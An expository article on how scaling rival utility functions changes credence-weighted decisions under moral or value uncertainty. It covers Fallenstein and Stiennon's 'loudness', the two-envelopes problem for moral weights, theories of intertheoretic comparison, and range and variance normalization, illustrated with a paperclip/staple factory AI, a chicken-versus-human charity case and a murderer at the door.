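# Scale normalization of rival utility functions and domination by high-stakes value hypotheses

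## Paperclips or staples: why a weighted sum of utility functions depends on their scales

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that knows what it values needs only one utility function, but many agents are unsure. A person may be undecided between two moral theories, and an artificial intelligence (AI) may not know which of several goals its designers intended. The usual proposal is to treat each candidate account of what is valuable as a *value hypothesis* with its own utility function. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability, its *credence*, and chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of utilities.

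This proposal leaves out how to choose the unit of each utility function, which utility theory makes arbitrary, much as nothing about length favors inches over centimeters. Changing the unit never alters a choice when the agent has only one utility function, but it can when that function is part of a sum, and the credences don't determine which unit to use. A hypothesis whose function happens to have very large values can therefore settle every decision, even when the agent thinks the hypothesis very unlikely. Philosophers have encountered this problem in work on moral uncertainty, and AI researchers have encountered it in designing systems that learn what to pursue. A rule that puts rival utility functions on one scale before the agent adds them is called a *normalization*.

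### What the numbers in a utility function mean

In expected utility theory, an agent choosing between acts with uncertain outcomes multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each act, and picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry without one has utility 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

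Both sets of numbers put the three outcomes in the same order but space them differently. On the first set, carrying the umbrella is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker would give it up only for a gamble with more than a 50% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. On the second set, it is a third of the way up, so a chance of just over one in three is enough. Leaving the umbrella at home is such a gamble, with a 40% chance of the best outcome, so the walker would take it only on the second set. Utilities therefore represent how an agent would gamble as well as which outcomes it prefers.

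John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent's utility function can be constructed from its preferences between gambles. They assumed that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences never run in a circle, that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough, and that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles does not reverse the preference between them. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The construction is simple when the number of outcomes is finite. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, that would make the agent indifferent between the gamble and having the intermediate outcome for certain.

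The choice of 0 and 1 was a convention, and any other pair of numbers would have served, provided the best outcome got the larger one. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant (a *positive affine transformation*) preserves every preference it represents, including preferences between gambles. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is also a positive affine transformation. A utility of 50 therefore means nothing by itself, but ratios of differences are meaningful, for instance that the step from one outcome to a second is twice the step from the second to a third.

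### A factory with two possible purposes

*Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014), a short technical note written after a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, uses the example of an AI that is unsure whether to maximize the number of paperclips or staples. In an illustration with invented figures, the AI runs a small factory for one shift and has credence 0.6 that only paperclips matter and 0.4 that only staples do. It can run the paperclip line, run the staple line, or split the shift between them. In the table, the first weighted sum assigns one unit of utility to each paperclip or staple, each under its own hypothesis. The second multiplies the staple function by ten.

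| Option | Paperclips made | Staples made | Weighted sum, 1 unit per staple | Weighted sum, 10 units per staple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip line | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Staple line | 0 | 100 | 40 | 400 |
| Split shift | 55 | 55 | 55 | 253 |

The AI runs the paperclip line if each staple is worth one unit, but if each is worth ten, the staple line wins by a wide margin. The preferences under each hypothesis are the same in both columns. If only staples matter, the split shift is as good as a gamble with a 55% chance of the staple line's output and a 45% chance of no staples, whether the utilities of the split shift and the staple line are 55 and 100 or 550 and 1,000. An agent certain that only staples matter would answer any question about staples the same way whichever of the two functions it was using.

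A multiplier well below ten is enough to change the AI's choice. The AI runs the paperclip line for multipliers up to about 1.23, splits the shift between 1.23 and 1.83, and runs the staple line above that. Low credence in staples offers little protection. In a straight choice between the two single lines, staples win once the multiplier exceeds the credence in paperclips divided by the credence in staples. That ratio is 1.5 in this example, 99 if the credence in staples is one in a hundred, and just under a million if it is one in a million. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such an improbable hypothesis decide because of the stakes it attaches to the choice.

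Adding a constant has no such effect. Suppose the staple function gains 1,000 units for every outcome. The three sums in the first column become 460, 440 and 455, and the paperclip line still has the highest. If a hypothesis has credence *p* and its utility function *u* becomes *ku* + *c*, its contribution to the sum changes from *pu* to *pku* + *pc*. The term *pc* is the same for every option, so it cannot change their ranking. The factor *k* can, because it multiplies the differences between options, and the ranking depends only on those differences. Multiplying every function in the sum by the same positive *k* leaves the ranking unchanged, because only the ratios between the scales matter.

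This argument implicitly assumes that the credence *p* is the same for every option. If an act could change how probable a hypothesis is, the term *pc* would vary from act to act, and the constants would matter too. Fallenstein and Stiennon rule this out by assuming that the AI's actions can affect the outcome and what the AI finds out, but not which preferences are the right ones.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

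Moral philosophers know the weighted-sum rule as *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*, where an option's choiceworthiness according to a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the rule mainly by arguing that uncertainty about morality should be treated like uncertainty about anything else. They consider a bet that pays one dollar if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. The answer is a necessary truth, as moral truths are often thought to be, but a person who has not done the calculation should still pay up to ten cents for the bet. They also describe Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about chickens' capacity for certain experiences (an empirical matter) or about which attributes make something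 a person (a moral one). They argue that it would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

Following only the most probable theory avoids adding up utilities on different scales, but it rules out hedging and makes the choice depend on how theories are counted. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Susan, who has equal credence in two views about the welfare of chimpanzees: that it has no moral value and that it has significant value. Two of her options are permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible hedge, but a rule that follows a single theory can never select it, since no theory ranks it first. To see why counting matters, suppose an agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, and so follows utilitarianism. If the agent then notices that utilitarianism comes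 in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, the rule switches to the rival, although nothing of substance has changed.

These are good reasons to take the size of moral reasons into account, but they do not supply a common measure of size. Susan's case assumes one, since it uses "slightly" and "extremely" in the same sense across both views. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the rule only where theories are *unit-comparable*, meaning that a difference between two options on one theory can be some definite multiple of a difference between two options on another. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) argues for the rule under the same restriction. In the factory case, unit-comparability would require a fact of the form "if staples are what matters, one staple matters as much as two paperclips would if paperclips were what mattered". At most one of the two weighted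 sums in the table is correct, and neither is if there is no such fact.

Philosophers dispute whether facts of this kind exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an agent who can save five people by killing one. She divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. The weighted sum can guide her only if four net deaths on the first theory are either worse or less bad than one forbidden killing on the second. It is hard to see what could make either answer true, especially since at least one of the theories must be false. Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden think this obstacle cannot be overcome, but Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli and others have defended versions of the rule.

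Machine-learning researchers have adopted the rule and face the same difficulty. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, study agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They point out that one could make such an agent maximize expected choiceworthiness by setting its reward equal to the credence-weighted sum of the values that each moral theory gives to its actions. They call this approach "scale-sensitive" because if one theory's values are in utils and another's are in micro-utils, the second theory's numbers will be a million times too large and it will have undue weight. A conversion factor would solve the problem if the two units were known to measure the same thing, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that any such factor exists between utilitarianism and a theory built on rules.

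More recent work often sets the question of scale aside. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. They study how the robot's circumstances should change its credences in utilitarianism and in an ethics of rules, and explicitly leave open how to assign numbers to each theory's values. Because the robot has little time and computing power to predict how many people the insulin would save, they lower its credence in utilitarianism for saving the insulin but not for saving the patient. Adding a constant to the utilitarian function would be harmless if this credence were the same for both options, but here it changes one option's score more than the other's. Each theory's zero point therefore needs justifying as well as its unit.

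Research on learning human values from behavior uses a similar sum. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each value its own reward and represents a person's priorities as weights on those rewards. The weights express importance rather than probability, but they depend on scale in the same way. Halving the unit of one reward doubles its numbers, so a weight half as large then describes the same person. A learned weight can therefore be interpreted as a measure of someone's priorities only if the unit of its reward is known.

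### Loudness: credence and scale as one number

Fallenstein and Stiennon show that this last observation holds for uncertainty about preferences in general. An agent's choices depend on credence and scale only through their product.

Let *P*(*m*) be the credence in hypothesis *m*, and let *u*ₘ be a utility function that represents the preferences the agent should have if *m* is correct. Write min(*u*ₘ) for the lowest value the function takes over all outcomes and range(*u*ₘ) for the distance between its lowest and highest values, which must be finite. Now define a normalized version that runs from 0 to 1:

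*n*ₘ = (*u*ₘ − min(*u*ₘ)) / range(*u*ₘ)

(If *u*ₘ is constant, so that its range is zero, set *n*ₘ to 0 everywhere.) Rearranging gives the original function as its range times its normalized version, plus a constant:

*u*ₘ = range(*u*ₘ) · *n*ₘ + min(*u*ₘ)

The agent wants the strategy *s* that maximizes the sum, over all hypotheses, of *P*(*m*) times the expected value of *u*ₘ if *m* is correct and the agent follows *s*. Substituting the expression for *u*ₘ splits the sum in two:

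Σ *P*(*m*) · range(*u*ₘ) · E[*n*ₘ | *m*, *s*] + Σ *P*(*m*) · min(*u*ₘ)

The second part does not contain *s*. It is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can drop it. What remains is a weighted sum of normalized functions in which the weight of each hypothesis is its credence times its range. Dividing every weight by their total changes no comparison between strategies, and it makes the weights add up to one:

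*L*(*m*) = *P*(*m*) · range(*u*ₘ) / Σ *P*(*m′*) · range(*u*ₘ′)

Fallenstein and Stiennon call *L*(*m*) the *loudness* of the hypothesis. In the factory, both functions run from 0 to 100 before rescaling. The products are 60 for paperclips and 40 for staples, so the loudnesses are 0.6 and 0.4, equal to the credences. After the tenfold rescaling, the products are 60 and 400, so the loudnesses are 0.13 and 0.87. The AI runs the line whose hypothesis has a loudness above 0.55, and splits the shift if neither does.

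The AI's credence in staples is still 0.4, even though staples have a loudness of 0.87. Loudnesses are non-negative and sum to one, as probabilities do, but they do not measure confidence. A second AI that was 87% confident in staples, and that used functions of equal range, would make the same choices from these options, so an observer who saw only what the two factories produced could not tell it from the AI with the inflated scale. A different way of normalizing would also give different loudnesses for the same behavior. Rescaling does not change the AI's beliefs about ordinary facts, because it multiplies the weight of every possible world in which a given hypothesis is correct by the same factor. For example, the AI's estimate of how many staples the machine will produce, supposing that staples are what matters, stays the same.

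The result halves the number of choices a designer has to make. With ten hypotheses, there seem to be nine free choices of credence and nine more of relative scale, but only nine numbers, the loudnesses, affect what the agent does. Fallenstein and Stiennon therefore suggest trying to choose good loudnesses directly. They also consider the objection that credences mean something and loudnesses do not. People have some idea how to assign probabilities, and if they also had some idea how to compare the strength of preferences under different hypotheses, it would make sense to settle the two separately and multiply. Fallenstein and Stiennon reply that people's idea of how to compare strengths is much shakier than their idea of how to assign probabilities. MacAskill has argued that intuition often does support comparisons of strength between moral theories, and they accept that it may do so in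 many cases but doubt that it always does.

Their doubt becomes stronger when the AI's task is to learn what another agent wants. Someone comparing moral theories can at least ask which makes the weightier claims, but an AI watching a factory owner to learn whether the owner prefers paperclips or staples has no comparable question to ask. It uses utility functions only because the owner's choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and those choices fit a function and ten times that function equally well. Nothing in the situation could make it true that the owner's preferences, if they are for staples, are twice as strong as they would have been if they were for paperclips. Even if the AI's credences rest on excellent evidence, each function's influence on the weighted sum is still arbitrary because it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

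The derivation is an identity and does not determine which loudnesses to choose. Fallenstein and Stiennon mention one possible standard, giving every function a range of 1, which would make loudness equal to credence. This is still a substantive choice, because it assumes that the gap between the best and the worst outcome matters equally under every hypothesis.

### When the uncertainty never resolves

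A mistaken scale would do limited damage if the agent were certain to discover the right hypothesis eventually. Once one hypothesis has all the credence, its scale no longer matters, because rescaling a single utility function doesn't change the agent's preferences. The damage is greatest when some of the agent's uncertainty is permanent.

Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an article on a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, begins with an agent for which eating cake has a utility of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if it was the other way around. This agent has a motive to study history, since that could tell it how much cake is worth. The article then replaces the assassination with a fair quantum coin flipped inside a sealed box, which is then destroyed with explosives. Heads makes *U*₁ the correct utility function, and tails makes it *U*₂. If the agent believes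 that it can never learn how the coin fell, it will behave from then on exactly as if it had one fixed and certain utility function, 0.5 · *U*₁ + 0.5 · *U*₂. The article therefore holds that moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) contains a more general version of the same point, for agents that are still learning. Any process that turns an agent's history of actions and observations into probabilities over reward functions can be used to define a single reward function. Its value for each complete history is the average of the candidates' values for that history, weighted by the probabilities the process assigns at the end of that history. An agent that maximizes the expected reward under whatever function it ends up learning maximizes the expectation of this single function.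 Unlike the weights in Arbital's fixed mixture, these weights can change with the evidence, but in both cases the agent has one objective, which depends on the scales of the candidate functions.

An error in the scales is therefore an error in the agent's objective. Suppose that a paperclip and a staple deserve equal weight under their respective hypotheses, that the designer has multiplied the staple function by ten by mistake, and that no further evidence is coming. The AI's effective objective is 0.6 for each paperclip plus 4 for each staple. It will give up six paperclips to make one more staple, when under the correct objective it would give up three staples to make anything more than two extra paperclips. It runs the staple line, which has a value of 40 under the correct objective, instead of the paperclip line, which has a value of 60. Making the AI more capable does not help, because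 it would then pursue the mistaken objective more effectively. And since the AI expects no observation to change its mind, it has no reason to ask its designer what the factory is for.

### The parallel with comparing people

Economists and philosophers encountered this problem in comparing different people's utilities long before anyone applied it to uncertain agents. If utility measures only a person's own preferences, then neither Alice's preferences nor Bob's determine how their utility scales compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice compares the assumption that 10 units for Alice equal 10 units for Bob to the assumption that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. Anyone who wants to distribute resources by adding up people's utilities must first choose a scale for each person, and multiplying Bob's function by ten will direct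 resources to Bob even though his preferences are unchanged. The formula for an uncertain agent is identical, with hypotheses in place of people and credences in place of people's weights. Fallenstein and Stiennon therefore point to the large literature on combining the preferences of a society's members as a source of ideas.

Fallenstein and Stiennon note that the two problems also differ in an important way because an uncertain agent can gather evidence. An AI that is unsure about paperclips and staples can ask someone, whereas no investigation will show whether Alice or Bob is "right" when they want different things. In Fallenstein and Stiennon's model, a strategy can begin with a question and let later actions depend on the answer.

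An observation that is three times as likely under the paperclip hypothesis as under the staple hypothesis triples the ratio of their loudnesses, just as it triples the ratio of their credences. Enough evidence will therefore overcome any finite error in the scales, although a larger error requires more evidence. On the original scales, the factory AI favors paperclips from the start. After the tenfold rescaling, it would need an observation about eight times as likely under the paperclip hypothesis as under the staple hypothesis before it ran the paperclip line.

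The scales also affect how long the AI will wait to learn which utility function is correct. Suppose it can use part of the shift to wait for an answer that is certain to be correct, then run the right line for the rest. A full shift on the right line yields 100 items under either hypothesis, so on the original scales an immediate answer would raise the weighted sum from 60 to 100, and the AI should be willing to wait for up to 40% of the shift. With the staple function multiplied by ten, an immediate answer would raise the sum only from 400 to 460, so the AI will wait for no more than 13% of the shift, even though it is just as uncertain as before.

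## Humans and chickens: choosing a shared unit of value

The factory AI's hypotheses assigned value to different goods, paperclips and staples. The choice of scale is harder to notice when two hypotheses assign value to the same goods in different proportions, because either good can seem to provide a shared unit. Suppose a charity can spare either one human or 1,000 chickens a certain amount of suffering. Its director has credence 0.5 in *equality*, the hypothesis that a chicken matters as much as a human, and 0.5 in *human priority*, that a chicken matters only a millionth as much. To decide, the director tries to work out how many chickens a human is worth on average.

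| | Human, if a human is always worth 1 | Chicken, if a human is always worth 1 | Human, if a chicken is always worth 1 | Chicken, if a chicken is always worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (credence 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human priority (credence 0.5) | 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5000005 | 500,000.5 | 1 |

If the human is the unit, a chicken is worth about half a human on average, so a human is worth two chickens and the charity should help the 1,000 chickens. If the chicken is the unit, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens and the charity should help the human.

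Both averages are calculated correctly and represent the hypotheses accurately. Whichever unit the director uses, a human is worth one chicken under equality and a million under human priority. But changing the unit from human to chicken multiplies every number in the human-priority row by a million and leaves the equality row unchanged. This is the staple problem with a larger multiplier. If the human-priority function is multiplied by *k*, a human is worth (1 + *k*) / (1 + *k*/1,000,000) chickens. This gives about 2 when *k* is 1, exactly 1,000 when *k* is 1,000, and 500,000.5 when *k* is a million. By choosing *k*, the director could get any answer between one chicken and a million without changing either credence.

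The director's credences have surprisingly little effect on the decision. The charity should help the chickens if the director's credence in equality is above about 0.1% when the human is the unit, or above 99.9% when the chicken is the unit.

### Envelopes and elephants

Brian Tomasik described this problem in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering. The name comes from an older puzzle in which one of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. Someone picks an envelope, calls the amount inside *x*, and reasons that the other is equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2. That averages 1.25*x*, so it seems better to switch, and then, by the same reasoning, to switch back. The mistake is that *x* stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, switching is equally likely to gain or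 lose $10, so on average it makes no difference.

In Tomasik's version, a person can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. Each elephant has a quarter as many neurons as the human (Tomasik notes that this estimate is outdated but keeps it for the example). The person is evenly divided between counting every individual equally and weighting individuals by brain size. If helping the human has a value of 1, helping the elephants has a value of either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25. If helping the elephants has a value of 1 instead, helping the human has a value of either 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25. Counting in dollars revealed the mistake in the envelope problem, but there is no obvious equivalent unit here.

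Tomasik argues that the puzzle can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose a person values only pleasure, measures it by the firing of certain neurons, and knows that a happy human scores 1. If two happy elephants together are equally likely to score ½ or 2, their expected score is 1.25, so creating them is better than creating the human. The numbers are the same as before, but they all belong to one utility function. When the two possibilities are different moral views, each has its own function, and either function can be multiplied by 1,000 without changing how it ranks the options. Multiplying the one that weights by brain size gives the human an average score of 500.5 and the two elephants 251.

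The choice of unit can even determine whether a life counts as good overall. Tomasik imagines Jim, who had a fairly pain-free childhood, developed cancer at 23 and suffered for several months before he died. One utilitarian thinks Jim's happiness outweighed his suffering ten to one, and another thinks his suffering outweighed his happiness ten to one. If both value the happiness at 10, they value the suffering at −1 and −100 respectively. With equal credence in each view, the average value of Jim's life is then −40.5. If both instead value the suffering at −1, they value the happiness at 10 and 0.1, and the average is +4.05.

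Treating the conversion factor as one more unknown and averaging over it gives results that depend on which unit is used. Suppose a unit on the human-priority scale is equally likely to be worth two units or half a unit on the equality scale. On average, it is worth 1.25 equality units, but an equality unit is also worth 1.25 human-priority units on average. The director now has two incompatible conversion factors, and averaging those would need a further conversion factor. The geometric mean of 2 and ½ is 1 in both directions, so using it avoids the contradiction. In the original case, the geometric mean makes a human worth 1,000 chickens. It treats the two units symmetrically, but that isn't evidence that a human is worth 1,000 chickens.

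Tomasik concludes that people should not average over moral weights at all. Someone might be evenly split between valuing a chicken at two-thirds of a human and valuing it at one-tenth. Averaging in human units values a chicken at 0.38 humans, so a human is worth 2.6 chickens, but averaging in chicken units makes a human worth 5.75 chickens. Tomasik would rather let the two views bargain over how to divide resources.

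### Finding common ground

Others think the content of the hypotheses can settle the unit. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), describes Clara, who is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is. If pleasure has the same value, for the same reasons, under both of the theories she considers, a unit of pleasure can serve as the unit for both. We can define a unit of beauty as the amount that is worth one unit of pleasure if beauty has value. The expected value of an option is then the pleasure it produces plus Clara's credence that beauty has value times the beauty it produces.

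The charity director has two candidates for a shared unit, because equality and human priority both value humans and chickens. On both views, helping two humans is twice as good as helping one, which suggests making the human the unit, but the same is true of chickens, which suggests making the chicken the unit. Andrew Sepielli once proposed that theories share a unit wherever their ratios match like this. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show that the proposal leads to a similar contradiction when applied to utilitarianism and a theory that gives priority to the worse off, and Sepielli has since abandoned it.

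Tarsney looks instead at why each theory assigns the values it does. His example is Simone, who is divided between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of people above it. If the weights differ because deprivation is bad in itself, apart from the suffering it involves, the worse off count for more than under utilitarianism. If they differ because people who already have enough can't demand that others care about them equally, the better off count for less.

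MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give an example closer to the director's. Thomas used to think that human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare, because humans are rational as well as sentient. He now thinks they are equally valuable. He may have decided that rationality adds nothing, in which case human welfare is worth less than he thought, or that animals are rational in the sense that matters, in which case animal welfare is worth more.

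The director can ask the same thing. Perhaps both hypotheses value sentience equally, and human priority adds a very large bonus for rationality. A chicken is then worth the same under both, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens, and the charity should help the human. Or perhaps both hypotheses agree on everything that makes a human valuable and disagree about how much of it a chicken has. A human is then worth the same under both, a human is worth two chickens, and the charity should help the chickens.

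Human priority might also have no further explanation. For Simone's case, Tarsney then suggests settling for rough limits. It seems reasonable to assume that a human is worth at least as much under human priority as under equality, and that a chicken is worth no more. Every *k* from one to a million meets that condition, so a human is worth somewhere between 2 and 500,000 chickens. The director can confidently help one human rather than one chicken, or a million chickens rather than one human, but still doesn't know whether to help one human or 1,000 chickens.

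MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that Tarsney's approach assumes too much. They imagine an agent with credence in three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on every theory that recognizes it, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that the agent needs some explanation of why one of the goods changes in value between theories. But a skeptic about comparison denies that the agent needs any such belief.

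### A scale that belongs to no theory

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer a scale that does not depend on what theories share, and they model it on mass. Some philosophers think that facts about mass are facts about how objects compare, such as one being twice as heavy as another. If so, it makes no sense to imagine everything having twice its actual mass. Others, including Brent Mundy, think that each object has a mass of its own and that the comparisons follow from it, so a world where everything had twice its mass would differ from ours. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord take the second approach to value. They hold that degrees of choiceworthiness exist independently of any particular theory, and that a theory assigns these degrees to options. Two theories can therefore rank all the options identically even though one assigns larger differences in choiceworthiness to every choice.

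If such a scale exists, there is a fact about how much a human matters under each version of human priority. The director still has to work out which version is most plausible. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend dividing credence among versions with different multipliers, and they think people have intuitions about which are credible. For example, they find it implausible that giving an affluent person an extra year of healthy life could be a million times as valuable under a theory that favors the worse off as under utilitarianism.

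Dividing credence in this way makes the average well defined, but a version with very little credence can dominate it. Suppose the director is 99% confident that, if human priority is correct, a human has the same value under it as under equality. The remaining 1%, which is only half a percent of the director's total credence, goes to the version on which a chicken has the same value under both. A human is then worth about 9,900 chickens instead of two, and the charity should help the human.

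### Doing without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr has suggested that an agent should assign credences to limited hypotheses about how much things matter, rather than to moral theories, and then maximize expected value. This gives the director a definite answer if the hypotheses concern amounts of value. If a human is certainly worth 1, and a chicken is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.000001 on the same scale, a human is worth about two chickens. But a director who has credences only about the ratio between a human's value and a chicken's can still use either of the original averages.

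Someone would still have to justify putting those amounts on one scale. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that this problem is not specific to theories and that Carr's method does not avoid it, although agents can still use the method.

According to Stefan Riedener's constructivism, comparisons between theories are whatever an uncertain agent would arrive at by deliberating ideally, under norms of good reasoning, about what to do given the uncertainty. They are not independent facts for the agent to discover. One possible norm is to revise existing beliefs as little as possible. Under that norm, a director who has firm beliefs about the value of human welfare, and has only recently begun to think about chickens, would hold the value of human welfare fixed across the theories and help the chickens. A director who was surest about the value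 of simple animal pleasures and pains might hold the value of chicken welfare fixed instead. The two directors could have the same credences in equality and human priority and still act differently.

Jacob Ross had earlier suggested inferring how theories compare from what it seems right for an uncertain agent to do. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this gets the explanation backward. They imagine Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give to the very poor. It seems right for her to give, but only because more seems to be at stake if Singer is correct. A constructivist can reply that there is no fact about the stakes independent of judgments about what she should do. If so, the director cannot decide between the human and the chickens by first finding out what is at stake.

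### Skepticism about comparison

James Hudson and Edward Gracely hold that differences in value are never comparable between moral theories, and John Broome that they almost never are. The most general argument for this view is that units in utility theory are arbitrary, which rules out comparison if a moral theory is only a ranking of options and gambles. If this view is right, no number from two to 500,000 is the correct answer for the director. It would still make sense to help one human rather than one chicken, since that is better under human priority and no worse under equality. But the choice between one human and 1,000 chickens would have no expected value.

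MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that this argument proves too much. Killing an animal seems plainly a much more serious wrong if animals have the rights humans have than if they don't, and saying so already means comparing moral views. They infer that a theory contains more than a ranking, including an account of what makes acts right or wrong. Their reply is persuasive against the claim that comparison is always impossible, but it helps less with the chickens, because people who accept that comparisons make sense can still disagree about which one to make.

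Tarsney adds that comparisons can also fail without moral uncertainty. A person who is certain of one moral theory may still be unable to weigh defending the country against caring for a sick relative, and nobody concludes from this that investors should ignore expected returns. He accepts that groups of comparable theories may be few and small. He suggests that where comparison fails, an agent may have to act on whichever group it thinks more probable. The director could not do this, because the director's credences are one half each.

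### Starting from human experience

Some researchers who compare the welfare of different species have recently argued that the human is the right unit because people know human experience directly. Someone with a migraine knows how bad it feels without knowing how many neurons are involved, and learning that the brain contains 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion would not make it feel any better. People don't know how much of the same experience a chicken has. On this account the director's uncertainty is about facts, as in Tomasik's example of measured pleasure, and a human is worth two chickens. The human unit also works if chickens feel nothing, whereas using the chicken as the unit would then mean dividing by zero.

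One objection is that an intelligent alien could reason the same way and take its own suffering as the unit. Suppose a human and an alien both think an alien is equally likely to matter twice as much as a human or half as much. Each will then value the other 1.25 times as much as itself, although they agree on every probability. Defenders of the human unit reply that the two have different evidence, because neither knows what the other's suffering is like.

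In a variant of the objection, a person lacks that evidence because they have forgotten what every feeling is like, so they have no reason to favor either unit. This person could predict that the alien would seem more valuable once the memories returned, whatever the memories turned out to be. Someone could exploit this by charging the person a penny to switch to helping humans and two pennies to switch back afterward. The defenders reply that no real person is in this position, since everyone already has experience of their own when they begin thinking about welfare.

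Human experience also contains more than one possible unit. A person may think it equally likely that a certain pain matters twice as much as a certain frustrated wish or half as much. In expectation, each will again matter 1.25 times as much as the other when the other is used as the unit.

How far the proposal helps the director depends on what the director is unsure about. Aboodi distinguishes the empirical question of whether fish can suffer as intensely as humans from the value question of whether their suffering is as bad. If the director doubts only that chickens feel pain as intensely as humans do, the human unit is well motivated and the charity should help the chickens. But a director might be certain that chickens feel pain just as intensely and still wonder whether pain is a million times worse in a rational being, which the director can't learn from knowing how a migraine feels.

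## The murderer at the door: range, variance and other normalization rules

The charity director looked for a unit of value that both hypotheses share. Another approach needs no shared unit and rescales each hypothesis by how spread out its own values are. The simplest version, which Fallenstein and Stiennon mention, gives every function the same range between its best and worst options. In the paperclip factory, this cancels the tenfold rescaling of the staple function, so the AI runs the paperclip line on either scale.

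Ted Lockhart proposed this rule for moral theories in 2000 and called it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Economists who compare different people's utilities call it the zero-one rule. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate its appeal with an agent evenly divided between two theories. One gives options A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 90 and 100. If the agent averages the raw numbers, C scores 50 and B scores 49.5, so C wins, but only because the second theory's numbers are larger. After range normalization, B scores 0.9 and the other two score 0.5, which makes B the natural compromise because it is nearly the best option on both theories.

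### Range normalization and the lie

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) describe a case in which range normalization goes badly wrong. Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives and nothing is worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying.

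Suppose that the family has four members, that each death would mean the loss of one happy life, and that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. The utilitarian values then run from −10 billion to +10 billion. Saving the family adds 4 on that range of 20 billion, or 0.0000000002 after normalization. The ban on lying has only two values, 1 for permitted options and 0 for forbidden ones, so a lie lowers the value by 1, which is the whole range.

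| Credence in the ban | Weighted cost of lying | Weighted gain from saving four people | Number of people a lie would have to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.000000000198 | about 202 million |
| 0.000001% | 0.00000001 | 0.0000000002 | about 200 |

If Sophie has 1% credence in the ban on lying, the expected loss from lying is about 50 million times the expected gain. At 0.000001% credence, the loss is still 50 times the gain, so she should tell the truth and let her family die. She may lie only if her credence in the ban is below about one in five billion.

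The problem is that the two ranges come from very different options. The utilitarian's best and worst outcomes are ones Sophie can never bring about, and everything she can do falls in a tiny part of the range between them. But under the ban, an everyday choice between lying and telling the truth covers the full range.

### Six measures of spread

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare six rules. Each divides a theory's function *u* by some measure of its spread, *S*(*u*), and then takes the credence-weighted sum:

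score of option *a* = Σ *p*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ(*a*) / *S*(*u*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the credence in theory *i*. Let *n* be the number of options, *μ* the mean of the values that *u* gives them, and *m* the median. The rules differ only in *S*:

- Range: max *u* − min *u*
- Max-mean: max *u* − *μ*
- Mean-min: *μ* − min *u*
- Variance: the standard deviation *σ* = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*u*(*a*) − *μ*)²]
- Mean absolute deviation from the median: (1/*n*) Σ |*u*(*a*) − *m*|
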